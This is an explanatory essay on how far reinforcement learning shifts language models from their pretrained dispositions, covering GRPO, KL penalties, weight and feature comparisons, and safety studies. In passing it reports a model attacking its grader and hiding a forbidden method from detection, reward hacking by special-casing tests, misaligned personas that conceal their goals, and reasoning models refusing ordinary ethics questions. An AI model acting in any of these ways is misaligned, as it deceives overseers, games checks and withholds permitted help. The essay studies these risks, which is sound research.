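# How far reinforcement learning moves language models from their pretrained dispositions

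## What is the argument that reinforcement learning changes a model only a little?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of training methods in which a system acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to act in ways that score well. AI developers use it late in the making of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For years it had a secondary role. Much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from scaling up training on text about a millionfold, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* recounts. OpenAI made later models, including o1, o3 and GPT-5, by adding large amounts of RL to a model already trained on text. These are called reasoning models because they write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer.

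Safety researchers learned much of what they know about how language models behave by testing how often chat assistants deceive, flatter or refuse dangerous requests. Those assistants had gone through little of this newer RL, but some researchers think the findings still largely apply to models that have gone through more. Their small-update argument is that RL mostly changes how often a model does things it could already do, so its dispositions (stable tendencies to act in a certain way across situations, such as honesty or seeking reward) stay close to those it learned from human text.

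### From predicting text to verifiable rewards

Training starts with pretraining. A developer feeds a neural network a huge amount of text, most of it written by people, and adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law and facts about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

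Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns the question-and-answer format by imitating example responses token by token. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, needed only about 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which response they would prefer. RL then pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. RLHF gives an assistant much of its warmth and polish, and developers used it early on to make models harmless as well as helpful.

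The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program replaces the reward model. The program compares a final answer with the known solution, or runs tests on code the model has written. It then gives the whole response a single score, called an outcome reward, which is often 1 for success and 0 for failure. In Tülu 3, RLVR was a small final stage with about 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek made RLVR central to training its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and ran it until scores on a range of benchmarks stopped improving.

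One training step shows what kind of change this produces. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), treats the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Take a math problem with a known answer. The current model writes, say, eight solutions, and the checker finds two correct and six wrong. GRPO then gives each solution an "advantage", its reward compared with the rest of the group:

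$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of solution $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make every token of the correct solutions more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable. Then the slightly changed model writes new solutions to new problems, and the cycle repeats.

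The arithmetic explains much of the intuition behind the small-update argument. If all eight solutions fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. If exactly one succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65, so GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly. With outcome rewards alone, then, GRPO can only strengthen what the model already does sometimes. But the model's distribution changes during training, so after a thousand steps, a solution that was out of reach at the start may turn up once in eight tries.

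Standard GRPO limits how far training moves the model in two ways. It clips each update, so that the update stops changing a token's probability once that probability has shifted past a set ratio since the model wrote the samples. Clipping doesn't limit the total change over many updates, so GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a frozen earlier copy of itself, called the reference policy. Lambert observes that many developers of reasoning models have turned this penalty off.

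### The premises

Written out as steps, the argument runs:

1. RL leaves a model close to the model it started from.
2. The starting model already had its dispositions, and they came mostly from human text.
3. A model that stays close to its starting point acts much as the starting point would have acted.
4. So the model's dispositions survive RL.
5. Reasoning models and chat assistants grow out of the same kind of starting point, so safety findings about chat assistants largely hold for reasoning models.

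Four kinds of evidence support the argument that reinforcement learning (RL) changes a model only a little. Many RL recipes penalize the policy for diverging from a reference policy. Comparisons of a model's stored weights before and after RL show that most do not change. Base models given many attempts at a problem often solve what their RL-trained versions solve in one. Researchers make this comparison using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Finally, a pass-or-fail reward conveys at most one bit of information about a response that may be thousands of tokens long, whereas pretraining has a target for every token.

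All four bear on premise 1, but none addresses premise 3, which the argument relies on heavily. Closeness in weights or in average probabilities is an aggregate over everything a model might write, and a disposition may appear in only a small part of that. A tiny average change could be spread thinly across all prompts or concentrated almost entirely in those where the model has a chance to cheat.

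Premise 2 has some direct experimental support. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on models with 6.9 billion weights each, trained from scratch on data that differed only in what it said about AI systems. Text about AI systems made the models more misaligned when a prompt told them they were AI assistants. Extra text showing AI in a good light improved their alignment scores, and this improvement persisted through post-training. The experiment therefore supports the claim that text sets dispositions, but OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that it did not test whether such effects persist through the reasoning training of frontier models, which is the kind of RL at issue here.

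Premise 1 is also a claim about particular training runs, so it can go out of date. Lambert puts the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 at 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the base model. RL's share of compute is growing, and by 2026 a single experiment on scaling RL could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Compute is, however, a poor measure of how far a model has moved.

### Two starting points

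"Close to its starting point" is ambiguous because a reasoning model can be compared with two earlier models. One is the base model, which will continue a sermon, a proof or a phishing email roughly as people write them, depending on the prompt. The other is the trained assistant, in which SFT and RLHF have narrowed that range of dispositions to helpful answers and refusals.

A reasoning model can behave much like its base model and still differ greatly from the assistant it was trained from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model refuses to write a phishing email 5% of the time, the assistant built on it refuses 95% of the time, and a reasoning model trained further from that assistant refuses 15% of the time. Everything the reasoning model writes might still be text that a person could have written, but the refusal rate researchers measured on the assistant would be almost useless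 for predicting the reasoning model's.

It is easy to confuse a model's closeness to its base model with its closeness to the instruction-tuned assistant. The human-like dispositions that proponents describe come from the base model, but the KL penalty in RLHF usually measures distance from the instruction-tuned assistant, and the safety findings that people would like to carry over are mostly about assistants. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, an April 2026 essay that defends the view that these dispositions are inherited, concedes that further fine-tuning on surprisingly little data can remove what post-training added, while the model's grasp of human norms remains. That is reassuring about what the model keeps from its base, but not for someone relying on an assistant's refusals, which are among the things fine-tuning can remove.

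Current recipes blur the picture further. Lambert describes four stages for DeepSeek-R1:

- SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, filtered from the output of an earlier RL-trained model;
- large-scale RLVR;
- another round of SFT, on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning problems, selected with the help of the newly trained model;
- a final round of RL that mixes verifiable rewards with human preferences.

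A researcher who compares the finished model with the one just before the last stage is using a baseline that RL had already shaped twice. Several developers have since gone further. They train separate specialist models with extensive RL, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, then train one final model to match them. A short distance between that final model and its immediate predecessor would be weak evidence about how far the final model is from the base model, or from any chat assistant.

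### Three strengths of the claim

People who say RL changes little can also mean different things by it. Some mean that RL adds no abilities. Lambert calls a broad version of this view the elicitation theory of post-training. In this theory, the base model holds the potential and later training draws it out, much as a Formula 1 team gets more speed from the same chassis over a season. In one of his examples, new post-training raised a small open model's average benchmark score from 35 to 48, while its pretraining stayed largely the same. But he now expects the theory to fit only lighter training recipes, not the compute-heavy training of frontier models.

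The claim is hard to test because a large jump in scores is compatible with it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) explains that a behavior can be so rare in the base model that single attempts never show it, yet a reward that favors it strongly enough can make it common, so that it looks like a new ability. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) adds that with ordinary pretrained models, researchers usually cannot tell whether a behavior was absent, merely improbable, or already present in the training text. There is also evidence against the claim in its absolute form. In experiments that directly altered the base model's distribution, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) confirmed that a response is easier to learn the more probable it was beforehand, but also found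 that a correct reward with frequent enough feedback could teach behaviors that had negligible probability in the base model.

A different claim is that RL adds no dispositions. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that a model inherits alignment from its training text, that post-training selects from what the model inherited, and that the model keeps this inheritance when developers turn it into an autonomous agent. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, likewise describe post-training as drawing out and refining one of the many characters that the model learned to simulate in pretraining.

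Evidence about abilities does not show that RL changes a model only a little, because RL can change a model's dispositions without adding any ability. Any competent base model can write code that passes a test suite by special-casing the tests. If RL turns that from a one-in-a-hundred occurrence into a habit, the model has gained a disposition, since a disposition is a matter of how reliably a model does something. The elicitation theory predicts this kind of reweighting of existing behaviors, which could also give a model a settled tendency toward reward hacking, meaning getting a high score by a route its designers did not intend.

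The Cosmos Institute essay responds to this by discussing troubling conduct by Mythos, an Anthropic model. In one case, Mythos attacked the model grading its work after a rejection. In others, it reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. The essay argues that these are the failings of people under pressure, and that models inherit the whole moral range of their sources. That may be so, and the claim then survives, but it is much less reassuring because the human record also includes fraud and sabotage.

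The most cautious version of the argument is that RL could add abilities or dispositions but has not yet done so to any great extent. Rohin Shah, who leads alignment and safety work on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, made a form of this argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025. He said that RL is very inefficient compared with pretraining, and that a substantial part of reasoning training teaches a model when to use steps it already knew. He therefore thought it would be surprising if RL soon built a private language of thought that people could not follow, though he expected that to happen eventually.

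Someone can accept that the update is small and still worry about misalignment. Shah considers catastrophic misalignment unlikely, but he gives little weight to the good behavior of current models because the problems that originally worried him, such as overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, had not yet arisen. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, he writes that relatively small amounts of RL just bring out a persona the base model already contains, and that developers were still mostly using amounts that small. He thinks enough RL on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company, would produce coherent agents with goals of their own. In early 2024, he had estimated a 20 to 25% chance that this would become a catastrophic problem.

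Hubinger assigned another 10 to 15% to the danger that RL selects a misaligned persona the model already learned in pretraining. This could happen even if RL adds nothing to the pretrained repertoire. A weak model plays a superintelligent AI badly, so that persona earns little reward and RL doesn't select it, but a stronger model plays it well. Hubinger worries that the highest-scoring personas will then include misaligned ones that are much better at hiding their misalignment.

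## How can the distance between a model and its RL-trained version be measured?

Researchers measure how far RL moves a model by comparing the original and trained models' output probabilities, weights, active internal features, or behavior in tests. These measures can lead to different conclusions about whether the model stayed close to where it started. With any of them, the choice of prompts or starting model can also make the same training run appear to change the model a little or a lot.

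### KL divergence per token and per response

The usual measure of distance between outputs is KL divergence. Let $P$ be the RL-trained model and $Q$ the reference policy. For a prompt $x$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y\mid x)\,\big(\ln P(y\mid x)-\ln Q(y\mid x)\big)$$

The sum runs over every possible response $y$. To estimate it, a researcher samples responses from $P$, divides each one's probability under $P$ by its probability under $Q$, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results. The estimated quantity, measured in nats, is zero only when the two models give every response the same probability, and it has no upper limit. At one nat, a typical response from $P$ is about 2.7 times as probable under $P$ as under $Q$.

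A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, which gives the chain rule:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and $T$ is the maximum length. At each position, the researcher measures the divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token, given the text $P$ has generated so far. These token divergences add up to the response divergence.

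Suppose the KL divergence averages 0.01 nats per token, which looks negligible. Over a 10,000-token chain of thought, this adds up to 100 nats, so a typical response is about 10⁴³ times as probable under the RL-trained model as under the reference. For a 200-token chat reply, the total is 2 nats, or a factor of about seven. The same model can therefore be used to argue that the update is small, by quoting 0.01 nats per token, or that it is large, by quoting 100 nats per response.

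Neither figure shows what changed. The hypothetical reasoning model refuses to write a phishing email 15% of the time, while the assistant it came from refused 95% of the time. That drop can take as little as 2.1 nats per response. Opening every answer with a harmless phrase that the reference model would have used once in a thousand answers takes 6.9 nats, more than three times that minimum.

KL also depends on which model supplies the samples. Two more invented cases can illustrate this. Model A used to answer a certain question in two equally common ways, and after RL it uses one of them 99.9% of the time. After RL, Model B does something in 10% of its responses that its reference did in one response in a million.

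| | Samples from the RL-trained model | Samples from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, which dropped an old habit | 0.69 nats | 2.76 nats |
| Model B, which gained a new one | 1.06 nats | 0.11 nats |

B has moved further by one measure and A by the other. Sampling from the RL-trained model works better for finding new misconduct, and GRPO's KL penalty uses this direction. Sampling from the reference is more sensitive to behavior the model has stopped showing. Published studies use both directions, so their figures are often not comparable.

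### Where in a response the change falls

Because token divergences add up, the same total can come from small changes at every token or large changes at a few. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, examines how the change is distributed. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions that other groups had trained with RLVR. One used a recipe called SimpleRL, and the other used DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise faster. Each RL-trained model wrote 32 responses to every problem in AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, and the team compared the base and RL-trained predictions at every token.

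The team used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each model's predicted token probabilities with the average of the two. Unlike KL divergence, it has the same value whichever model comes first and cannot exceed 0.69 nats, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate the statistics. It was near zero at more than 83% of token positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The same base model trained with SFT diverged at many more positions. Even where the RL-trained model differed clearly from the base model, its most likely token was usually among the base model's top three. At these positions, only about 5% of the DAPO model's most likely tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model.

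Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the context nearly determines many tokens, such as digits and operators, and any two competent models would agree on them. The contrast with SFT is therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

To find out whether the few divergent tokens mattered, the team swapped them. The base model wrote the response, but the RL-trained model chose the next token wherever the divergence passed a threshold. The team also ran the test with the models' roles reversed. The counts below leave out swaps in which both models chose the same token.

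| Test and RL recipe | RL tokens put into base responses | Base model's accuracy | Base tokens put into RL responses | RL model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 3.9% (38 tokens) | 8.2% → over 25% | 5.0% (29 tokens) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 7.8% (280 tokens) | 8.2% → over 44% | 10.1% (173 tokens) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 1.5% (13 tokens) | 5.3% → over 14% | 4.7% (31 tokens) | 12.7% → under 4% |
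| AIME 2025, DAPO | 6.5% (230 tokens) | 5.0% → over 33% | 9.9% (181 tokens) | 32.0% → under 4.5% |

The gains and losses grew gradually with the number of swaps allowed. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have seen them as interchangeable with the originals, but they still changed how the solution continued.

This experiment gives some support to the small-update argument, since RL mostly chose among continuations to which the base model already gave high probability. But changing fewer than one token in ten raised accuracy from 8% to 44%, so a small share of changed tokens does not imply a small effect. The base model also needed help to reach that accuracy, because the procedure used the RL-trained model at every position to decide where to intervene. The tests covered mathematics and science questions, so it is still unknown whether changes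 in honesty or reward seeking are equally concentrated.

Distance also doesn't show which way the model moved. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), from the same Alibaba team, found that the spread of KL values looked almost identical on text from the base model and text from the RL-trained one. A signed measure, the log of a token's probability after RL minus the log of its probability before, did separate the two kinds of text. When the team used this measure to choose which tokens to swap, it recovered the RL-trained model's accuracy by replacing about 10% of tokens, fewer than when it chose them by KL.

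### Weights and internal features

Anyone who has both models can easily compute the distance between their weights. One measure, in the appendix to *Sparse but Critical*, adds up the absolute changes in all the weights and divides by the summed absolute sizes of the old and new weights. With equal amounts of data and equal numbers of steps, this distance was 0.00143 for RL and 0.00347 for SFT on Qwen2.5-32B, and 0.00136 for RL and 0.00944 for SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A distance of 0.00143 means that the total change was about 0.3% of the total size of the weights. Update sparsity, the share of weights whose stored value is the same before and after training, doesn't measure how far each weight moved.

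Neither the size nor the sparsity of the weight change has a fixed relation to behavior. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes many weights, but the network still computes exactly what it did before. A tiny change in a direction the network is sensitive to can alter its output a great deal. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that neither measure consistently predicted how much a model forgets during fine-tuning.

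Researchers can also compare the two models' internal features, which are closer to what a model computes. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that often corresponds to a recognizable concept. Researchers train a crosscoder, an additional network that learns to reconstruct both models' activity from one common list of features. They then score each feature by how much it contributes to reconstructing each model's activity. A score of 0.5 means that the two models share the feature equally, and a score near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to the RL-trained model.

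Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained RL and SFT versions of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on identical data. Most features scored around 0.5 under both methods, though SFT quickly introduced many specialized features while RL changed features more gradually. The RL version of the 4B model nevertheless solved 77% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH500, compared with 26% for its base model. Shi and colleagues traced part of the improvement to a small set of features that were more active in the RL-trained model on problems only it could solve. Disabling these features significantly reduced the RL-trained model's performance on a range of tasks, and amplifying them in the base model improved its performance.

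This overlap may be overstated. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that standard crosscoders favor shared features, and introduces a design that reserves some features for each model alone. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) tests this design on a 3B model before and after RL taught it to use tools. Across 48 crosscoders, the reserved features captured the strongest differences between the two models but did not fully isolate what RL had added.

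*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can shrink toward zero while their internal representations stay dissimilar. The proof uses specially constructed pairs of models. Such a mismatch is less likely between an RL-trained model and its reference, because training starts from the reference's weights, but a small KL divergence alone can't rule it out.

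### Does distance predict changes in conduct?

For safety, researchers need to know how the model's behavior changed. They can test this directly by giving both models the same prompts and scoring the responses, but they have to know what to look for. KL reflects any change in the output distribution, including changes nobody thought to test for, so it would be a useful warning signal if a larger KL reliably meant a larger change in behavior.

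Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of measurement in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* They compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned assistants on safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethics, privacy and questions about recent events. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, they also estimated the KL between the models before and after each of four kinds of training, sampling from the later model. One kind turned a base model into an assistant. The other three turned an assistant into a reasoning model through RL, SFT or distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger one.

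| Route | KL on toxicity prompts | Toxicity score | KL on ethics prompts | Ordinary ethics questions refused | Stereotyped responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to assistant | 23 | 11.9 | 9 | 0% | 16% |
| Assistant to RL | 346 | 23.6 | 19 | 46% | 43% |
| Assistant to SFT | 474 | 40.4 | 410 | 100% | 16% |
| Assistant to distilled | 357 | 23.3 | 27 | 50% | 39% |

All these scores come from neutral prompts that don't try to provoke bad behavior, and each is for the model at the end of its route. The assistant's scores in the top row are the baseline for the other three.

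In the toxicity and ethics columns, ranking the models by distance roughly matches ranking them by how much their results changed. The SFT model moved furthest and changed most, while the RL and distilled models were close to each other in both distance and change. Kini and colleagues take this to suggest that drift is a useful diagnostic, though they stress that their analysis is not causal. The pattern is based on only three reasoning models, and the rest of their data fits it less well.

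A given number of nats did not correspond to a fixed amount of change in behavior. On ethics prompts, the RL model moved only 19 nats from the assistant but refused almost half of the ordinary moral questions that the assistant had always answered. On toxicity prompts, it moved 346 nats, and its toxicity score rose by 12 points out of 100. Response length may explain some of this, since the toxicity prompts called for about 150 words and the ethics prompts for a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong".

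Within a single model, KL also stayed almost the same while the gap in toxicity nearly doubled. When the system prompt encouraged toxic writing, the SFT model was 474 nats from the assistant and scored 16 points higher on toxicity. When the prompt forbade toxic writing, the distance was 465 nats and the gap was 31 points.

Stereotyping matched the KL measurements least well. The SFT model was furthest from the assistant on every set of prompts where Kini and colleagues measured KL, yet on neutral prompts it gave stereotyped responses no more often than the assistant did, while the RL model's rate rose from 16% to 43%. They did not measure KL on the stereotyping prompts. KL there might have predicted the result, but KL on the other prompts would have wrongly predicted a larger change in the SFT model. The high rate after RL also did not hold across model sizes. Three RL-trained models of different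 sizes averaged 14.4% on neutral prompts, but nearly all of that came from the 1.5B model, and the other two had rates of 0% and 0.16%.

### How the starting point and the prompts can reverse a verdict

That 1.5B model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, also shows why the choice of reference model matters. Its developers describe it as an RL-trained version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the distilled model in the bottom row, so its distance from the assistant includes any changes that distillation had already made. Compared with the distilled model, its toxicity score is 0.3 points higher, its stereotyping rate 4 points higher and its refusal rate on ethics questions 3 points lower. RL therefore seems to have changed these scores very little, although a comparison with the assistant would suggest that it transformed the model's behavior.

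That reading favors the claim that RL moves a model only a little, but it doesn't justify drawing conclusions about reasoning models from chat assistants. Someone who relied on the assistant's scores would have been wrong about DeepScaleR, whichever stage of training was responsible.

The choice of prompts can also reverse a result. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. For similar gains on the new task, RL moved the model less than SFT did and lowered its scores on unrelated benchmarks less. KL on the new task's prompts, measured on responses sampled from the original model, predicted this drop well, accounting for 71% of the variation in the language models and 96% in a small image-classification network.

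In the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct answers lay closest to the original model's output and used them for SFT. The resulting model forgot even less than the RL-trained one. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from how close the trained model ends up to the original, and RL tends to keep it close because the model learns from its own samples.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ordering with the same 3B model and a science dataset that Shenfeld and colleagues had also used. The RL model had a larger KL than the SFT model but forgot less. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model relied on for the task, compared with 52% for SFT. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on benchmarks for older abilities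 instead of on the new task. They also started RL from the SFT model, so the two experiments differ in more than the prompts used to measure KL. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a result between these two. KL and forgetting had a correlation of 0.52, but in some cases the model with the larger KL forgot less.

These experiments mostly measured lost abilities, but a model can keep all its abilities while becoming more willing to deceive. Even a perfect prediction of forgetting would therefore not show how far RL moves a model from its pretrained dispositions.

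### What a fair measurement on a frontier model would need

All the KL figures above come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. For a frontier model, a fair measurement would need saved copies of the base model, the assistant if there was one, and the model immediately before and after each round of RL. Without them, nobody can separate the effect of RL from that of the SFT or distillation around it. The evaluator would also need each version's token probabilities on the same text, which outsiders usually cannot get for a closed model.

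The prompts should include situations where the model could show the disposition being measured. For cheating, one such situation is a coding task with a test suite that the model could tamper with, since mathematics problems alone would reveal little. Results should include KL divergence in both directions, per token and per response, along with response lengths and the spread across prompts, because a single average can obscure a large change in rare behavior.

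Behavioral tests need baselines. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first compared a model with itself. Two sets of answers from an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 percentage points on questions about self-interest, so a difference of that size between two models could be noise. Kaplan then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The version trained only on correct advice served as the baseline, which separated the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

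A developer could calibrate KL for RL in a similar way by training one version of a model on tasks where cheating is rewarded and another on matched tasks where it isn't. The developer could then measure each version's KL from the starting model in nats and compare how the two versions behave. The results would help developers interpret a figure such as 100 nats, which has no clear meaning now.

Kaplan's results also show that a test can easily miss a change. One version of Qwen3.5-9B was trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful. When it reasoned before answering, it gave the aligned answer to questions about self-interest only 1.2 points less often than the baseline, a difference too small to detect. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. This model was fine-tuned on example answers, so these results don't measure how much RL changes a model. But an evaluator who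 tested a reasoning model only in its default mode, with reasoning on, could wrongly report that its dispositions had survived training.

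## How firmly does a KL penalty hold a model to its reference policy?

A KL penalty lowers the training objective by a fixed amount, β, for every nat of divergence between a model and its reference policy. It sets no maximum distance, so a large enough gain in reward can justify any move. A larger β holds the model more firmly, and for a pass-or-fail reward the effect can be calculated exactly. At the values of β in the experiments below, the penalty does little to stop a model from adopting whatever behavior earns the reward.

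### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt. Let $P$ be the model in training, $Q$ the reference policy and $r(y)$ the reward for response $y$. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence:

$$J(P)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* why developers want the KL penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, even when the reward measures quality perfectly. When researchers trained earlier language models on reward alone, for tasks such as translation and story generation, the text became less fluent and more repetitive.

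With the penalty, the best policy is the reference policy multiplied by an exponential of the reward:

$$P^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,Q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\ln P^*(y)-\beta\ln Q(y)+\beta\ln Z$. Putting that into the objective cancels the terms in $Q$ and leaves

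$$J(P)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when $P$ equals $P^*$ and lowers the objective otherwise, so $P^*$ is the optimal policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) connects this proof to older work that treats control problems as statistical inference.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. β sets how much weight the evidence carries. A strong penalty produces a modest update, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) puts it, while a very weak one amounts to taking the reward as the absolute truth. On this reading, RL adds one piece of information to the old model, which is close to what proponents of the small-update argument have in mind.

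The formula also gives "reweighting" an exact sense. For any two responses $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{P^*(a)}{P^*(b)}=\frac{Q(a)}{Q(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their relative probability is the same as under the reference policy. The best policy's correct answers therefore have the same mix of styles, tones and methods as the reference policy's.

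A disposition can still change. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time, and 20% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones express uncertainty. Overall, about 60% of its answers express uncertainty. If RL raises its success rate to nearly 100% by pure reweighting, that figure falls to about 20%, even though the reward did not depend on whether answers expressed uncertainty.

A response with exactly zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under $P^*$. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, argue that this limits a penalized model to what the reference could already do. But a language model gives some probability to almost any text, so this limit is rarely absolute. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored zero on a hard subset of AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts per problem, but it scored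 25% after GRPO with the usual KL penalty.

### What the penalty does to a 1% success rate

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the formula reduces to a rule about odds. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the best policy multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$. For a problem that the reference solves 1% of the time, the results are:

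| β | Odds multiplied by | Success rate at the optimum | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 nats |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.08 nats |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.56 nats |
| 0.01 | about 3 × 10⁴³ | almost exactly 100% | 4.61 nats |

At β = 0.5 the penalty blocks most of the change, and at β = 0.1 it allows nearly all of it. Reducing β below 0.1 makes almost no difference to this problem.

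Published experiments tend to use a weak KL penalty or none. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, trained models on mathematics with a default β of 0.01. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tried values from 0.001 to 0.1 but left the penalty out of their main runs because they had not seen it improve performance. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty for their language models.

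At β = 0.01, one point of reward offsets 100 nats, the whole distance in the earlier example of a 10,000-token chain of thought. A model could start with a success probability as low as 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the best policy under this penalty would still succeed about half the time. In practice the model would never sample a successful response, so the difficulty of finding one limits learning at this setting, and the penalty hardly matters.

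GRPO loosens the hold further because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. In the earlier group of eight solutions with two correct, the raw rewards of right and wrong answers differed by 1, but their advantages differed by 2.31. For pass-or-fail rewards, the gap in advantages is always at least 2, so a given β restrains the model at most half as much as the table suggests. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that with repeated GRPO updates the success rate settles at a level that depends on β and the reference policy's own success rate, and is always higher than the reference's.

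A developer can also weaken the penalty without changing β, by replacing the reference with the current model partway through training. Deng and colleagues propose an algorithm that does this after every round. Under the standard penalty, each replacement lets the odds of success grow by another factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. One round at β = 1 raises a 1% success rate only to 2.7%, but ten such rounds raise it to 99.6%, the same as a single round at β = 0.1. The KL from the latest reference stays small throughout.

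The last column of the table levels off at 4.61 nats because a policy that always succeeds must be at least that far from the reference. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the closest such policy is the one a developer would get by sampling from the reference and discarding every failure. Its distance from the reference is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the reference's success rate. This is 4.6 nats for a 1% success rate, less than the harmless opening phrase added in the earlier example, and 13.8 nats for a rate of one in a million.

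### When the shortcut is likelier than the solution

Even if RL finds the successful policy nearest to the reference, and so should disturb little else, that policy may not solve the task honestly. Nearness depends on how likely the reference was to write each response, and on a hard task it may have been very unlikely to write an honest solution.

Suppose the reference policy solves a coding problem honestly once in 100 million attempts and special-cases the tests once in 10,000, and the checker passes both kinds of code. Both earn a reward of 1, so the optimal policy keeps their relative probability the same, and hacks make up 99.99% of passing responses at every value of β. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy hacks 69% of the time and fails 31% of the time. At β = 0.01, it almost always hacks.

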